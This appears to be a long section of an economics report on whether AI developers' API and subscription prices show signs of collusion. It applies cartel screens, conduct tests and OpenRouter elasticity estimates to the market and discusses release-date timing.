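When a firm's marginal cost falls, a lower price usually becomes more profitable. The size of the cut depends partly on whether the firm takes its rivals' profits into account. In the two-seller market described earlier, suppose the cost of a unit falls from 1 to 0.8. The independent price falls by about 0.19, so buyers get 93 per cent of the saving. The joint-profit price falls by only about 0.05, or 25 per cent of the saving. With other demand curves the gap could be smaller or reversed, so an investigator would need some evidence about demand before drawing strong conclusions from how far prices fall.

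Harrington and Imhof show, for example, that the urethane cartel's prices remained very stable while input costs fluctuated widely. In Ohio, dairies bidding to supply milk to schools charged less when their transport costs were higher. This makes little sense for a competing dairy, but it fits a scheme in which dairies colluded near their plants and competed for schools further away.

AI developers don't publish the marginal cost of running a model. The prices of open-weight models give a rough idea of how that cost changes over time, because a host that charges far above cost should lose customers to other hosts. Demirer and colleagues found that these prices tended to fall over a model's life. If closed models also became cheaper to run, their developers were keeping most of the saving on older models.

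The result of this screen is therefore probably positive too, but a developer acting alone could also have good reasons to keep the savings. Customers who stay with an old model may have built software around it and be slow to leave. The developer may also want them to move to its new model. And if computing capacity is scarce, the real cost of serving one customer is what another would have paid for the same chips, and that amount need not fall when the software becomes more efficient.

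Falling prices don't settle the question either. Suppose a developer's cost per million tokens falls from $10 to $2 and it cuts its price from $12 to $6. Its margin has risen from 17 to 67 per cent. Keeping its $2 markup would have brought the price down to $4, and keeping the same percentage margin would have brought it down to $2.40. The 35 per cent fall in token prices between June and October 2026 is therefore compatible with either more or less competition, depending on what happened to costs.

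A rising margin would not prove collusion, because a developer whose model has become better than its rivals' can earn a higher margin without colluding. Estimating how much higher requires evidence on how customers respond to prices.

### Sudden breaks and the price war of 2024

Firms that start or stop colluding set prices differently, which can leave a sudden break in the data. A cartel can hide its beginning by raising prices gradually, but it has much less control over its collapse, so Harrington and Imhof consider collapses easier to detect. In their example, Mexico's largest public health provider bought generic drugs by auction. The prices it paid for insulin and calcium were high and steady, then suddenly became much lower and more variable.

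Sometimes a break in the price pattern marks the start of collusion. The price of citric acid fell steeply before producers formed a cartel, rose from mid-1991 until late 1992 and then levelled off. Harrington argues that competition is unlikely to produce a steep fall followed by years of steady increases, unless demand or supply is cyclical.

Statisticians often check for a break with a Chow test. They fit one trend to the prices before a given date and another to the prices after it, then test whether the two trends differ by more than chance would explain. Harrington (2004) warns in *Detecting Cartels* that the date must be chosen using something other than the price series, such as the founding of a trade association. Analysts who search the prices for the date with the largest break will find false breaks too often.

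Du searched 60 AI prices for the date of the strongest break and found it in May 2024, with a test statistic of 5.74. Du puts the probability of getting this result by chance at 0.5 per cent, but that figure would be correct only if the date had been chosen in advance. Standard tables that allow for the search put the 5 per cent threshold at about 5.9 for this kind of test, so the break falls just short of statistical significance at that level.

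Independent evidence also shows that pricing changed that spring. The Chinese developer DeepSeek launched its V2 model at $0.14 per million input tokens. Within weeks, Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97 per cent and Baidu made two models free. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for the original GPT-4, and in July it launched GPT-4o mini at $0.15.

High prices followed by a collapse could be a sign of a cartel breaking up, as the vitamin C cartel did when Chinese manufacturers expanded. But AI prices were not steady before the collapse. OpenAI had already cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $10 with the launch of GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. DeepSeek also had a cheaper technology. Its models contain many specialised parts and use only a few of them for each token. In the later V3 model, according to Du, this reduced the computing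 needed per token by a factor of about 18. Prices would also have fallen sharply in a competitive market after an innovation like that. Oxera (2018), an economics consultancy, lists technology shifts among the reasons why a competitive market can look collusive.

The aftermath doesn't look much like the citric acid cartel. DeepSeek raised the price of V3 in February 2025, but it had already announced that the launch price was temporary. A month earlier it had released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI was charging $15 for its own reasoning model, o1.

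Du takes this gap as proof that OpenAI's price reflected market power, arguing that no firm could profitably charge $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. This assumes that DeepSeek made a profit at that price and that the two models cost about the same to run. Even if Du is right, OpenAI could have had market power simply because it was the first to sell such a model.

### Why a price war does not rule out collusion

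A price war can help sustain collusion, as in the earlier case of firms that start one whenever their sales collapse. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that watch the market price because they can't see how much their rivals produce. If the price drops below a chosen trigger, they compete for a fixed time and then go back to colluding.

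A numerical example shows how this deters cheating. Take four firms that each earn 0.25 a quarter when they collude and nothing during a price war, with a discount factor d of 0.97. Suppose weak demand pushes the price below the trigger in one collusive quarter out of ten, and each war lasts four quarters. The value to a firm of taking part is

V = 0.25 / [(1 − d) + 0.1 × (d − d⁵)] ≈ 6.1

Without any wars it would be 8.3, so the wars are costly, but taking part is still far better than competing permanently. Suppose a firm could raise its profit this quarter from 0.25 to 0.40 by secretly producing more, but this would increase the chance of a war from 10 to 50 per cent. A war reduces the firm's future profits by (d − d⁵) × V, or about 0.68. Raising the chance of that loss by 40 percentage points costs the firm 0.27 on average, more than the 0.15 it would gain, so it doesn't cheat.

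In this example, the market spends 29 per cent of its time in price wars, even though no firm ever cheats. The firms know that weak demand caused each war, but they fight anyway because cheating would go unpunished if they ignored low prices.

The classic evidence comes from the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railroads that set rates for carrying freight from Chicago to the east coast in the 1880s. It operated openly because it predated the Sherman Act. Robert Porter studied its rates in 1983, and Glenn Ellison returned to them in 1994. Harrington reports that both found switches between collusive and competitive periods. Their studies are good evidence that price wars can occur within a cartel, but because this cartel was already known to exist, they don't show that economists could have discovered a secret one from its prices.

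The AI market lacks several conditions that Green and Porter's theory requires. The theory assumes a stable industry in which firms sell identical products, choose only how much to produce, and cannot monitor one another accurately. AI models differ, and the market changes every few months. List prices are also public, so the theory fits negotiated discounts better. Green and Porter also thought the scheme so complicated that firms would probably need an explicit agreement to run it.

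If the price cuts of summer 2026 were a punishment, prices should later return to their old level without any change in cost or demand. The closest example so far is Google's increase in December, but that was the scheduled end of a launch discount. Fierce competition remains the simpler explanation for the cuts, though it would become less convincing if several developers restored their old prices together.

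Small samples can also create the false appearance of a price war. Du compared the prices of reasoning models and other models in each quarter. Reasoning models cost 18.8 times as much as other models in late 2024, about half as much in early 2025 and 23.4 times as much in the following quarter. The low figure comes from the launch of DeepSeek's R1. The ratio could swing this much without any developer changing the price of an existing model, although the pattern resembles collusion breaking down and then recovering.

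### Matching prices and joint increases

Harrington calls the evidence that parallel prices indicate collusion ambiguous, though they are the pattern most people associate with it. Competing firms can match each other's prices for the reasons given earlier, and cartel members could easily avoid submitting identical bids.

AI subscriptions cluster at a few round prices. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month in February 2023, Anthropic launched Claude Pro at $20 that September, and Google followed with a $19.99 plan in February 2024. OpenAI introduced a $200 plan in December 2024, and Anthropic did the same four months later. A newcomer might match a price customers already know to avoid looking expensive or inferior. But round numbers also make tacit collusion easier, because rivals can settle on $20 without discussing it. Matching prices alone therefore can't show whether the firms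 are competing or colluding.

Uniform prices would be more suspicious if other terms of sale were uniform too. According to Harrington, the members of a cartel in industrial and medical gases fixed the price of the gas, the transport charge and the cylinder rent. Otherwise a member could have kept to the agreed gas price and cheated by offering free delivery. The auction houses Christie's and Sotheby's agreed on their commission rates and at least six other contract terms.

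AI developers have not matched each other to that extent. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same headline prices but very different charges for cached text, and the usage limits on the two firms' $200 plans change at different times. If the developers had agreed on headline prices, each could still easily have undercut the other by charging less for cached text or raising its usage limits.

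Harrington considers a rise in list prices more suspicious when discounts also become rarer, because uniform prices are easier for a cartel to police. Anthropic's reported practice of ending discounts at a usage cap fits part of this pattern, but OpenAI was cutting prices at the time, so the two firms were not withdrawing discounts together.

Screening 2026 prices for parallel increases turns up almost nothing. The main list-price changes were OpenAI's 80 per cent cut to GPT-5.6 Luna, Anthropic's cancelled increase and the end of Google's launch discount. This is some evidence of competition, though weaker than it would be in an industry with stable costs, because colluding firms can widen their margins without ever raising prices if they cut them more slowly than costs fall.

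Market shares help to fill this gap. Cartels often freeze them, because a member that gains customers is probably cheating. In the European cartel for sorbates, a type of food preservative, the German firm Hoechst's allocated share stayed between 51 and 53 per cent from 1979 to 1994. By contrast, Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models in December, none of which had existed in February, handled about 60 per cent of its tokens. OpenRouter's customers may switch more readily than most, but among companies using both Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools, Anthropic's share of spending also fell by a third in 2026. Developers that had tacitly divided the market would be unlikely to tolerate changes this large.

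### How far AI prices have fallen

Most price screens assume that the product stays the same. AI models improve so quickly that an investigator has to adjust prices for quality before applying one, and the method of adjustment can completely change the result.

| What the investigator follows | Period | Change in price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average price paid on OpenRouter | 2025 | Roughly flat, at about $1 |
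| OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 | March 2023 to April 2025 | $30 to $2, a 15-fold fall |
| Cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 | About two years | A roughly 1,000-fold fall |

The average from Demirer and colleagues stayed flat because customers kept moving to better models. It also leaves out discounts for cached text. The same study's 1,000-fold fall applies to a customer who was satisfied with GPT-4 and always switched to the cheapest equivalent. A customer who stayed with OpenAI and upgraded along the line of models that Du follows would have seen the price halve about every six months. All three figures can be correct, but only the flat average resembles a stable collusive price.

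Prices also vary widely between models with similar test scores. At almost any level on the capability index that Demirer and colleagues used, the most expensive models cost up to 100 times as much as the cheapest. Much of the gap is the premium on closed models described earlier. If an investigator treated open-weight prices as the competitive benchmark, nearly every leading closed model would look overpriced, but customers may be paying for something the index doesn't measure. Even for the same open-weight model, hosts charge widely different prices, and faster hosts tend to charge more.

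Du's results show how sorting models into categories can affect price trends. Du found that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, but that flagship prices had no clear downward trend. Du defined flagship models partly by price, as those costing more than $5 per million input tokens, so a top model that launches at $2 doesn't count as a flagship and can't pull down the flagship average. The lack of a clear decline could therefore result from this definition rather than from collusion at the top of the market.

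Estimates of quality-adjusted price changes also depend on how the quality index is scaled. Suppose an old model scores 40 and costs $4, while its successor scores 60 and costs $6. The price per point is unchanged at 10 cents. But Demirer and colleagues found that each additional point was associated with a price about 3.9 per cent higher. On that basis, a model scoring 60 should cost about $8.70, so a price of $6 counts as a 31 per cent cut. Neither calculation is clearly right. Demirer and colleagues warn that a one-point gain may be worth more at one end of the scale than at the other, and test scores alone explained about a tenth of the variation in prices.

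Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, suggest measuring quality in dollars instead. They add up the cost of running a model, the expected cost of its mistakes and, where it matters, the cost of waiting for an answer. On difficult mathematics questions, they found that reasoning models were better value once a mistake cost more than one cent, if the customer didn't mind waiting. With waiting time valued at $10 a minute, a mistake had to cost about $10 before the slower reasoning models were worth it.

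Under this method, the same price change can be a rise for one customer and a cut for another. Suppose an old model costs $0.10 per task and fails 20 per cent of the time, while a new one costs $0.12 and fails 10 per cent of the time. The full cost per task, including failures, rises from $0.12 to $0.13 for a customer who loses $0.10 on each failure, but falls from $2.10 to $1.12 for one who loses $10. An investigator would therefore have to test for collusion separately among customers with different needs, and be wary of a result that appeared under only one quality index.

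Screens of subscription prices can also miss price increases made through usage limits. Suppose a $200 plan allows 400 coding tasks a month and the developer lowers the limit to 250. A customer who uses the full allowance now pays $0.80 per task instead of $0.50, a 60 per cent increase, while a customer who runs 100 tasks pays the same as before. The variance screen would show a steady price because the subscription still costs $200.

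Developers sometimes tighten limits because they are short of computing capacity, so several could do it at once without colluding. To distinguish a shortage from collusion, an investigator would need records of how many tasks subscribers completed before and after each change, and of how much spare capacity each developer had at the time. A shortage would not explain why a developer cut its limits while its own chips stood idle.

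## Estimating margins: do prices fit independent or joint pricing?

Price patterns alone can't show whether $10 is a lot to charge for a model's output, because that depends on whether the output costs $7 or $4 to produce, and developers don't disclose this figure. Economists instead infer the cost from how customers respond to prices. They first estimate demand. Then, for each conduct model, which is an assumption about how firms set prices, such as independently or jointly, they calculate the margin that would have maximised profit. Subtracting that margin from the actual price gives the marginal cost the firm must have had if the assumption were true. Economists then judge which of these costs is credible.

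### Two costs behind one price

In the simplest case, two numbers describe demand. The own-price elasticity, e, is the percentage of its sales that a firm loses when it alone raises its price by one per cent. The diversion ratio, D, is the share of those lost sales that goes to a given rival.

Suppose two similar developers each charge $10 and have 100 customers, with an elasticity of 3 and a diversion ratio of 0.4. If one raises its price by 10 cents, it collects about $10 more from its customers but loses three of them. At the most profitable price, the gain and the loss cancel out, so each customer must bring in about $3.33 in profit and cost about $6.67 to serve.

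If the two developers set prices jointly, they care less about customers who move from one to the other. Of the three who leave, 1.2 on average go to the other product and bring in just as much profit there. Only 1.8 are really lost, so each must be worth about $5.56, and the cost is $4.44. The general formulas for two such products are

independent pricing: margin = 1 / e

joint pricing: margin = 1 / [e × (1 − D)]

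Here, independent pricing implies a margin of 33 per cent and joint pricing implies 56 per cent. The $10 price is compatible with both, so the investigator has to find out whether the cost is closer to $6.67 or $4.44.

The two-seller market from the start of the report offers a way to check the method, because its true cost is 1. An investigator who knew the demand curve but not the cost would get these results:

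| Observed price | Elasticity | Diversion ratio | Cost if pricing is independent | Cost if pricing is joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (sellers compete) | 3.1 | 0.89 | 1.00 | −2.89 |
| 1.93 (sellers collude) | 4.9 | 0.57 | 1.53 | 1.00 |

Assuming joint pricing when the sellers compete implies a negative cost, which is impossible. Assuming independent pricing when they collude gives a cost estimate 53 per cent too high. Even a rough idea of the true cost would be enough to pick the right model in both cases.

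The elasticity is higher when the sellers collude because they have raised the price to where more customers are ready to leave. Taking an elasticity of 4.9 as a sign of healthy competition would be a mistake that antitrust economists call the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case about packaging.

Developers sell several models each, so even one that ignores its rivals' profits considers customers who switch between its own models when it sets prices. This raises its margin under independent pricing, and an investigator who left it out would mistake part of an ordinary margin for collusion. In the $10 example, if 10 per cent of the customers who leave a model choose another from the same developer and 40 per cent choose a rival's, the independent margin rises from 33 to 37 per cent.

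### Cars, cereal and beer

In 1955 American car sales rose and quality-adjusted prices fell, and the next year both changes reversed. In the best-known early use of this method, *Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry* (Bresnahan, 1987) compared models of collusive and competitive pricing for each year. The collusive model fitted 1954 and 1956, and the competitive one fitted 1955, which suggested a one-year price war.

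If the manufacturers compete, a car should have a smaller margin when its closest substitute comes from a rival than when the same company makes both. If they collude, the margin shouldn't depend on who makes the substitute. Bresnahan could therefore look for collusion without seeing the manufacturers' cost records.

The result depends heavily on the model of demand, which determines which cars count as close substitutes. Rapson later rebuilt Bresnahan's dataset in *Tacit collusion in the 1950's automobile industry?* and used a model in which customers could substitute between cars in more varied ways. According to *The 1955 automobile price war?*, a blog post on the two papers, Rapson's work suggests that some of Bresnahan's assumptions may not hold.

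*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984) offers another explanation for 1955. It argues that colluding firms may have to lower their prices when demand is high, because a firm then gains most from undercutting, and it includes the 1950s car industry among its examples. On this account, the manufacturers may have kept colluding in 1955, but at a lower price.

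Aviv Nevo's 2001 study of breakfast cereal shows why high margins alone don't prove collusion. Earlier economists had considered the industry a classic case of near-collusive pricing. Nevo calculated what margins would be if each brand were priced separately, if each company priced all its own brands together, and if all the companies set prices jointly. The margins in the industry's accounts were close to those in the second case. Customers' attachment to particular brands and the companies' large portfolios of brands were enough to explain why cereal was so profitable.

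In a 2017 paper, Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg reached the opposite conclusion about American beer. The brewers Miller and Coors combined their US operations in 2008, and soon afterwards both the new company and its main rival, Anheuser-Busch, abruptly raised their prices. The merger gave the new company a reason to charge more, but Anheuser-Busch was not part of it. Miller and Weinberg found that Anheuser-Busch's increase was too large to be an independent response, and estimated that prices were 6 to 8 per cent higher than they would have been under independent pricing.

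They did this by estimating how much weight each brewer gave to the other's profit. A weight of 0 means independent pricing and 1 means fully joint pricing. In the $10 example, a weight of 0.5 would give a margin of 42 per cent and a cost of $5.83. Tacit collusion may well be partial like this, so an investigator who tests only the two extremes could miss it.

### Events that separate the models

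Investigators often have no reliable cost figure to compare with the costs a conduct model implies, but they can still test the model by checking whether those implied costs behave sensibly. *Testing Firm Conduct* (Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues, 2023) sets out the reasoning, which builds on work by Steven Berry and Philip Haile. Price equals markup plus cost, so if the investigator has chosen the right model, an event that changes a firm's markup without affecting its costs should leave its implied cost unchanged. Economists call such an event, or a variable that measures it, an instrument.

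A rise in a rival's costs can serve this purpose. If seller 2's cost in the two-seller market rises from 1 to 1.2 and seller 1's stays the same, the new prices are:

| | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pricing | 1.47 → 1.53 | 1.47 → 1.61 |
| Joint pricing | 1.93 → 1.87 | 1.93 → 2.07 |

Seller 2's price rises by about 0.14 under both independent and joint pricing, so it barely helps to tell them apart. Seller 1's price rises under independent pricing because its rival has become less attractive, but falls under joint pricing because the sellers now want customers to choose the product that is cheaper to supply.

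Suppose the sellers are colluding but an investigator assumes they price independently. The investigator's estimate of seller 1's cost would drop from 1.53 to 1.38 even though that cost hadn't changed. That drop is a reason to reject independent pricing, even if the investigator doesn't know that the true cost is 1.

For AI developers, the closest equivalent might be a jump in the rental price of one manufacturer's chips. It would raise costs for a developer that rents those chips, but not for one that designs its own. Launches of rival models and changes in what customers want could also help. But the list prices of closed models rarely change. Neither independent nor joint pricing predicts a price that stays the same while costs and rivals change, so an investigator would have to study launch prices or negotiated discounts.

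Even a valid instrument can be useless if it barely affects the markup, or if both conduct models predict the same effect. Duarte and colleagues tested five models of how yogurt manufacturers and shops set prices. The implied margins ruled out only one. Several commonly used instruments had almost no power to distinguish between the other four. Stronger instruments supported a model in which manufacturers set the retail price.

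*A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (2025) cites research identifying cost pass-through, or how much of a change in cost reaches the price, as a key guide to choosing instruments. In a 2021 study of whether shared shareholders soften competition, Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson instead used machine learning to combine all the available sources of variation into one instrument. Duarte and colleagues prefer to keep the sources separate, because pooling them can dilute the strong instruments and hide signs that the model is wrong. They accept a conclusion only if every strong instrument supports it.

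They also recommend testing which of two models fits better, rather than whether either fits perfectly. Every model of demand or cost is somewhat wrong, so with enough data a test of absolute fit will reject even the right account of how the firms behave, whereas a comparison can still favour it. But if neither model has the right account, the comparison can only identify the one that fits less badly.

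Many older studies estimated a single conduct parameter, running from 0 for perfect competition to 1 for joint monopoly pricing, instead of comparing complete models. They usually inferred it from how much prices moved when demand changed. In 1999 the economist Kenneth Corts showed that this method measures how margins respond to demand, which can be very different from how high margins are.

Suppose a group of firms would earn the most by charging $5 above cost in a normal month and $6 in a boom month. They collude tacitly, but the temptation to undercut is stronger in a boom, so they never charge more than $5 above cost. An economist who can't observe their costs sees that the price doesn't change with demand, and so estimates the parameter as 0 and counts the $5 markup as part of cost.

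This error would be especially likely with AI prices. OpenRouter's most popular models processed three times as many tokens per week in February 2026 as in August 2025, while the list prices of individual models barely changed. A conduct parameter estimated from those figures would probably be close to 0 whether or not the developers were colluding.

### How AI customers respond to prices

Conduct tests require an elasticity for each developer's models, but economists have only rough substitutes so far. Demirer and colleagues estimated elasticities from more than 32,000 daily observations of companies that host open-weight models on OpenRouter. The elasticity was 0.55 when they compared hosts without controlling for the model each offered. It rose to 1.08 when they compared hosts of the same model, and to 1.11 when they also controlled for the day and for lasting differences between hosts.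 The uncertainty range for the last estimate is about 0.7 to 1.5.

Closed models are harder to study because their prices change little. In a New York University thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) found that changes in individual models' prices over time made up only 0.02 per cent of all price variation in the data. Lisk therefore combined 53 models into 20 products, such as one developer's flagship models or its cheapest ones. A product's average price changes more, but partly because customers switch between the models within it. The average elasticity was 0.78.

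Lisk also had to assume how much AI use took place outside OpenRouter, since some customers who leave a product go elsewhere or stop using AI for the task. The figure of 0.78 assumes that the total market is twice the observed usage. Assuming 1.5 times the observed usage raises the figure to 1.10. Assuming 3 times makes the model break down, since it then implies that customers buy more when the price rises.

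The most direct evidence comes from a sale that OpenAI ran through OpenRouter between 27 July and 14 August 2026, with large discounts on two new models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. OpenAI also cut their list prices three days into the sale, which brought the total reduction to 60 per cent for Terra and 90 per cent for Luna. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Use of Sol, a third model launched on the same day but not discounted, rose by only 11 per cent.

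These increases imply elasticities of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna, calculated by dividing the logarithm of the change in use by the logarithm of the change in price. Comparing the two models with Sol removes some of the effect of general growth. But Terra and Luna were less than three weeks old when the sale began, so they might have grown faster than Sol even without it.

Diversion ratios are even less certain. Lisk found that when one product's price rises by 1 per cent, use of another product rises on average by about 0.13 per cent if it is of the same type, open or closed, and by less than 0.01 per cent if it is of the other type. If all products had equal usage, each rival of the same type would gain roughly 16 per cent of the usage the first product lost, and each rival of the other type about 1 per cent. This suggests that open-weight models compete mainly with one another,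 at least on OpenRouter.

Model launches also give some evidence of where customers go. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its gains almost exactly matched the losses of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and rival models lost very little. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released that month, seemed to bring in new usage instead of taking it from established models. Fradkin suggests that some programmers may have preferred Anthropic's models and upgraded when they could.

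If rivals really are such weak substitutes, collusion will be hard to detect with a conduct test. When the diversion ratio in the $10 example falls from 0.4 to 0.05, the implied cost is $6.67 under independent pricing and $6.49 under joint pricing, and no outside estimate of an AI developer's costs is accurate enough to show which is right. The developers would also have little to gain from colluding on price, because few of the customers one lost would go to the other.

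The sale on Terra and Luna points to stronger rivalry. The two models' combined share of OpenRouter tokens rose by 7.1 percentage points, and about three-quarters of that gain came from other developers. This fraction isn't a true diversion ratio, because a developer can lose share without losing customers when total use is growing. Most other developers processed more tokens during the sale than before it, but Anthropic's volume fell, so it is the most likely to have lost business to OpenAI.

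Fradkin's evidence on multihoming, the use of several models at once, is also hard to translate into diversion. Two popular coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet most, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second. This could mean that each programmer switches freely between the two models, or that different programmers are loyal to different models. If Claude's price rose, many customers would switch to Google in the first case and few would in the second.

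### Why an elasticity near one is misleading

Most of the available estimates lie close to 1. Put into the formula for independent pricing, they imply extraordinary margins:

| Estimate | Elasticity | Margin if read as 1/e |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues, all hosts compared | 0.55 | 182% |
| Demirer and colleagues, hosts of the same model | 1.08 | 93% |
| Demirer and colleagues, also allowing for day and host | 1.11 | 90% |
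| Lisk, market twice observed use | 0.78 | 128% |
| Lisk, market 1.5 times observed use | 1.10 | 91% |
| OpenRouter, Luna sale | 1.1 | 88% |
| OpenRouter, Terra sale | 1.9 | 53% |

A margin above 100 per cent would require a negative cost. No firm maximising its immediate profit would keep its price at a level where the elasticity is below 1, because it could charge more, earn more revenue and serve fewer customers. An estimate of 0.55 or 0.78 is therefore either wrong or a sign that the firm has other aims, and in neither case is it evidence for either conduct model.

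The estimates just above 1 imply implausibly large margins, although they look more reasonable. Demirer and colleagues measured the elasticity facing hosts of open-weight models, not developers of closed ones. If the formula applied, a host in their data would have a margin of 90 per cent, even though it may be competing with ten others that sell the same model. A margin that large should attract a host willing to charge half as much.

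The measured elasticity may be too low because prices and demand influence each other. A busy host might raise its price just as customers arrive, which makes them look indifferent to the increase. A host already at full computing capacity also can't sell more by cutting its price. Demirer and colleagues saw a sign of this in their preferred results, where faster service went with slightly lower use, probably because heavy use slows a host down.

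OpenRouter's software can choose a host for customers who don't want to choose one themselves, partly based on price. Some of the response to a price cut therefore comes from the software, and customers who buy directly from a host may respond less.

A company may need months to rebuild its software around a cheaper model, so estimates based on daily price changes capture only its first reaction. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, concludes that overall demand is not very sensitive to price. It also reports that hobbyists favor cheap models, while companies will pay high prices for important tasks. An average elasticity might therefore not describe either group.

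The end of the OpenRouter sale shows how badly a short window of data can mislead. When the discount expired on 15 August, the prices of Terra and Luna doubled, yet their combined daily use over the next six days was 38 per cent higher than during the sale. The increase is more likely to have come from some large customers who had tried the models during the sale and were still moving work over to them than from a preference for higher prices. About a third of those who had used the models during the sale kept using them afterwards.

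### What open-weight hosts reveal about costs

The elasticity estimates are too weak to identify the true cost, so an investigator would need other evidence. The best public evidence is again the prices of open-weight models, whose hosts compete with one another and don't pay for training. Nagle and Yue (2025) argue in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that these prices can be used to estimate the marginal cost of running such models.

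They found that closed models on OpenRouter cost about six times as much as open-weight ones on average. If both cost the same to run and hosts of open-weight models priced at cost, closed-model developers would have a margin of about 83 per cent. Demirer and colleagues found a larger price gap between models with similar benchmark scores, which would imply a margin of about 90 per cent under the same assumptions.

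These figures happen to resemble the margins implied by an elasticity just above 1, but the two calculations don't support each other. The calculation behind these figures assumes that hosts sell at cost, whereas the elasticity calculation implies that the hosts whose elasticity Demirer and colleagues measured keep 90 per cent of the price.

Even a reliable margin estimate of 83 per cent would not show whether developers price independently or jointly. It fits independent pricing if a closed model's elasticity is 1.2, and joint pricing if the elasticity is 2.0 and the diversion ratio is 0.4. An investigator would have to measure the elasticity for closed models accurately enough to distinguish 1.2 from 2.0, and current estimates are far less accurate than that.

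There are also good reasons to doubt the 83 per cent figure. A closed model may need more computing per token than an open-weight model with similar scores, so the host's price may understate the closed model's cost. The benchmark also depends on which host the investigator chooses. The cheapest host may be losing money to win customers, or may be saving on computing by running the model at lower numerical precision.

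OpenAI disclosed a little about its costs when it cut Luna's list price by 80 per cent, saying that its models had made its infrastructure more efficient. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* reports that deployment costs fell by 20 per cent and that the models produce tokens more than 15 per cent faster. If these savings were separate and both reduced the cost of a token, they would lower that cost by about 30 per cent, which leaves most of the price cut unexplained.

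The cut also gives a rough lower limit for Luna's earlier margin. The price of a million input tokens fell from $1 to $0.20. If the new price covered the cost of running the model and that cost had fallen by 30 per cent, the old cost was at most $0.29 and the old margin was at least 71 per cent. If OpenAI was selling below cost after the cut, the old margin could have been smaller. A large margin on a model three weeks old may also only mean that OpenAI had set the launch price too high.

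### Where the static model breaks down

Both margin formulas assume that a firm maximizes only its current profit. AI developers have strong reasons to think further ahead. Lisk suggests that they may be charging less than the most profitable short-run price to attract users, gather data, and win customers who will find it costly to leave once they have built their software around one model.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave some support for this in September 2026, when she mentioned the Luna price cut and said that the company's revenue from business customers had grown by 32 per cent between June and July (Fortune, 2026). The growth seems to have come from a larger share of the market.

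The OpenRouter sale was also hard to justify by immediate profit alone, at least for Luna. At a tenth of the launch price, OpenAI processed 13.8 times as many Luna tokens but earned only 38 per cent more revenue. The sale would have raised its profit only if running Luna cost less than about 3 per cent of the launch price, or 3 cents per million input tokens. For Terra the equivalent limit was a more plausible 27 per cent.

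Pricing for growth can hide collusion. Suppose the developers in the $10 example have a true cost of $6.44, and each sale brings another $2 of profit later because the customer stays. They will set prices as if their cost were $4.44, so if they are colluding, they will charge $10. An investigator who learns the true cost will see that it is close to $6.67, the cost at which independent developers would charge $10, and will wrongly clear them.

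A shortage of computing capacity causes the opposite error, making independent pricing look joint. Suppose the running cost is $4.44 and the developers price independently, but every chip is in use. Serving one customer now means turning away another, and if that lost sale was worth $2.23 after running costs, an independent developer will charge $10. The investigator's cost estimate then matches joint pricing exactly, although the developers are only rationing scarce chips. Tunguz, in *There's not enough AI*, quotes the head of the chip maker Nvidia as saying that cloud providers had sold out of its processors, so the problem is real.

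Developers can use investors' money to sell at a loss for years. If a developer's running costs exceed its price, its margin is negative, which neither formula can produce. The developers could still be colluding, because two that each lose $3 on a sale might have lost $5 if they had competed harder. To detect such collusion, an investigator would need to know what future profits the developers expected in return for their losses.

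The cost of training a model also complicates the estimate. It doesn't change with the number of tokens sold, so it isn't part of marginal cost, but the developer still has to recover it. If training costs $1 billion and the developer sells 500 trillion tokens at $10 per million, it needs $2 of every $10 to pay for training. Some margin is therefore necessary even in a competitive market. An investigator who counted training as a running cost would calculate a much lower margin from the same accounts.

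Almost all the public estimates also come from one marketplace, OpenRouter, which Nagle and Yue put at just under 1 per cent of the market for running language models. OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so customers with their own contracts and software are probably less sensitive to price than the estimates suggest. The estimates leave out subscriptions, and a subscriber who hasn't reached the usage limit pays nothing for an extra token.

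Even the unit of sale may change. Friar said she would like to charge business customers for completed work instead of tokens. A price per finished task would be closer to what customers value, but economists would have to re-estimate demand from scratch, and only the developers have the task records they would need.

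## Third step: release dates and the pace of improvement

Developers that charged identical prices could still compete hard over when to launch. Release dates are public, unlike costs, so an outsider can study them without estimating demand first. Economic theory predicts, perhaps surprisingly, that rivals will often launch close together, while firms that coordinate will tend to spread their launches out.

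### Why rivals bunch together

The reasoning comes from a 1929 model by the economist Harold Hotelling and can be illustrated with flights. Suppose two airlines each run one flight a day at the same fixed fare. Passengers' preferred departure times are spread evenly from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., and everyone takes the flight closest to the time they want. With flights at 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., each airline carries half the passengers. But if the first airline moves its flight to 3 p.m., it wins everyone who wants to leave before 3.30, or 71 per cent of the total. The other airline has the same incentive to move, and neither wants to change its timetable only when both flights leave at 1 p.m. Each airline still carries half the passengers, but they now leave on average three hours from their preferred time instead of an hour and a half.

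An airline that owned both flights would gain nothing by scheduling them close together, because it would only take passengers from itself. Two airlines that coordinated their timetables would keep their flights apart for the same reason.

Salvanes, Steen and Sørgard explain in *Hotelling in the air?* that a firm may also move away from its rival to soften price competition. Theory therefore predicts bunching most clearly where prices are fixed or firms collude on them. The prediction also depends on the number of firms. With three firms offering one product each, some firm can always gain by moving, so the model has no stable outcome. This makes it hard to apply to a market led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

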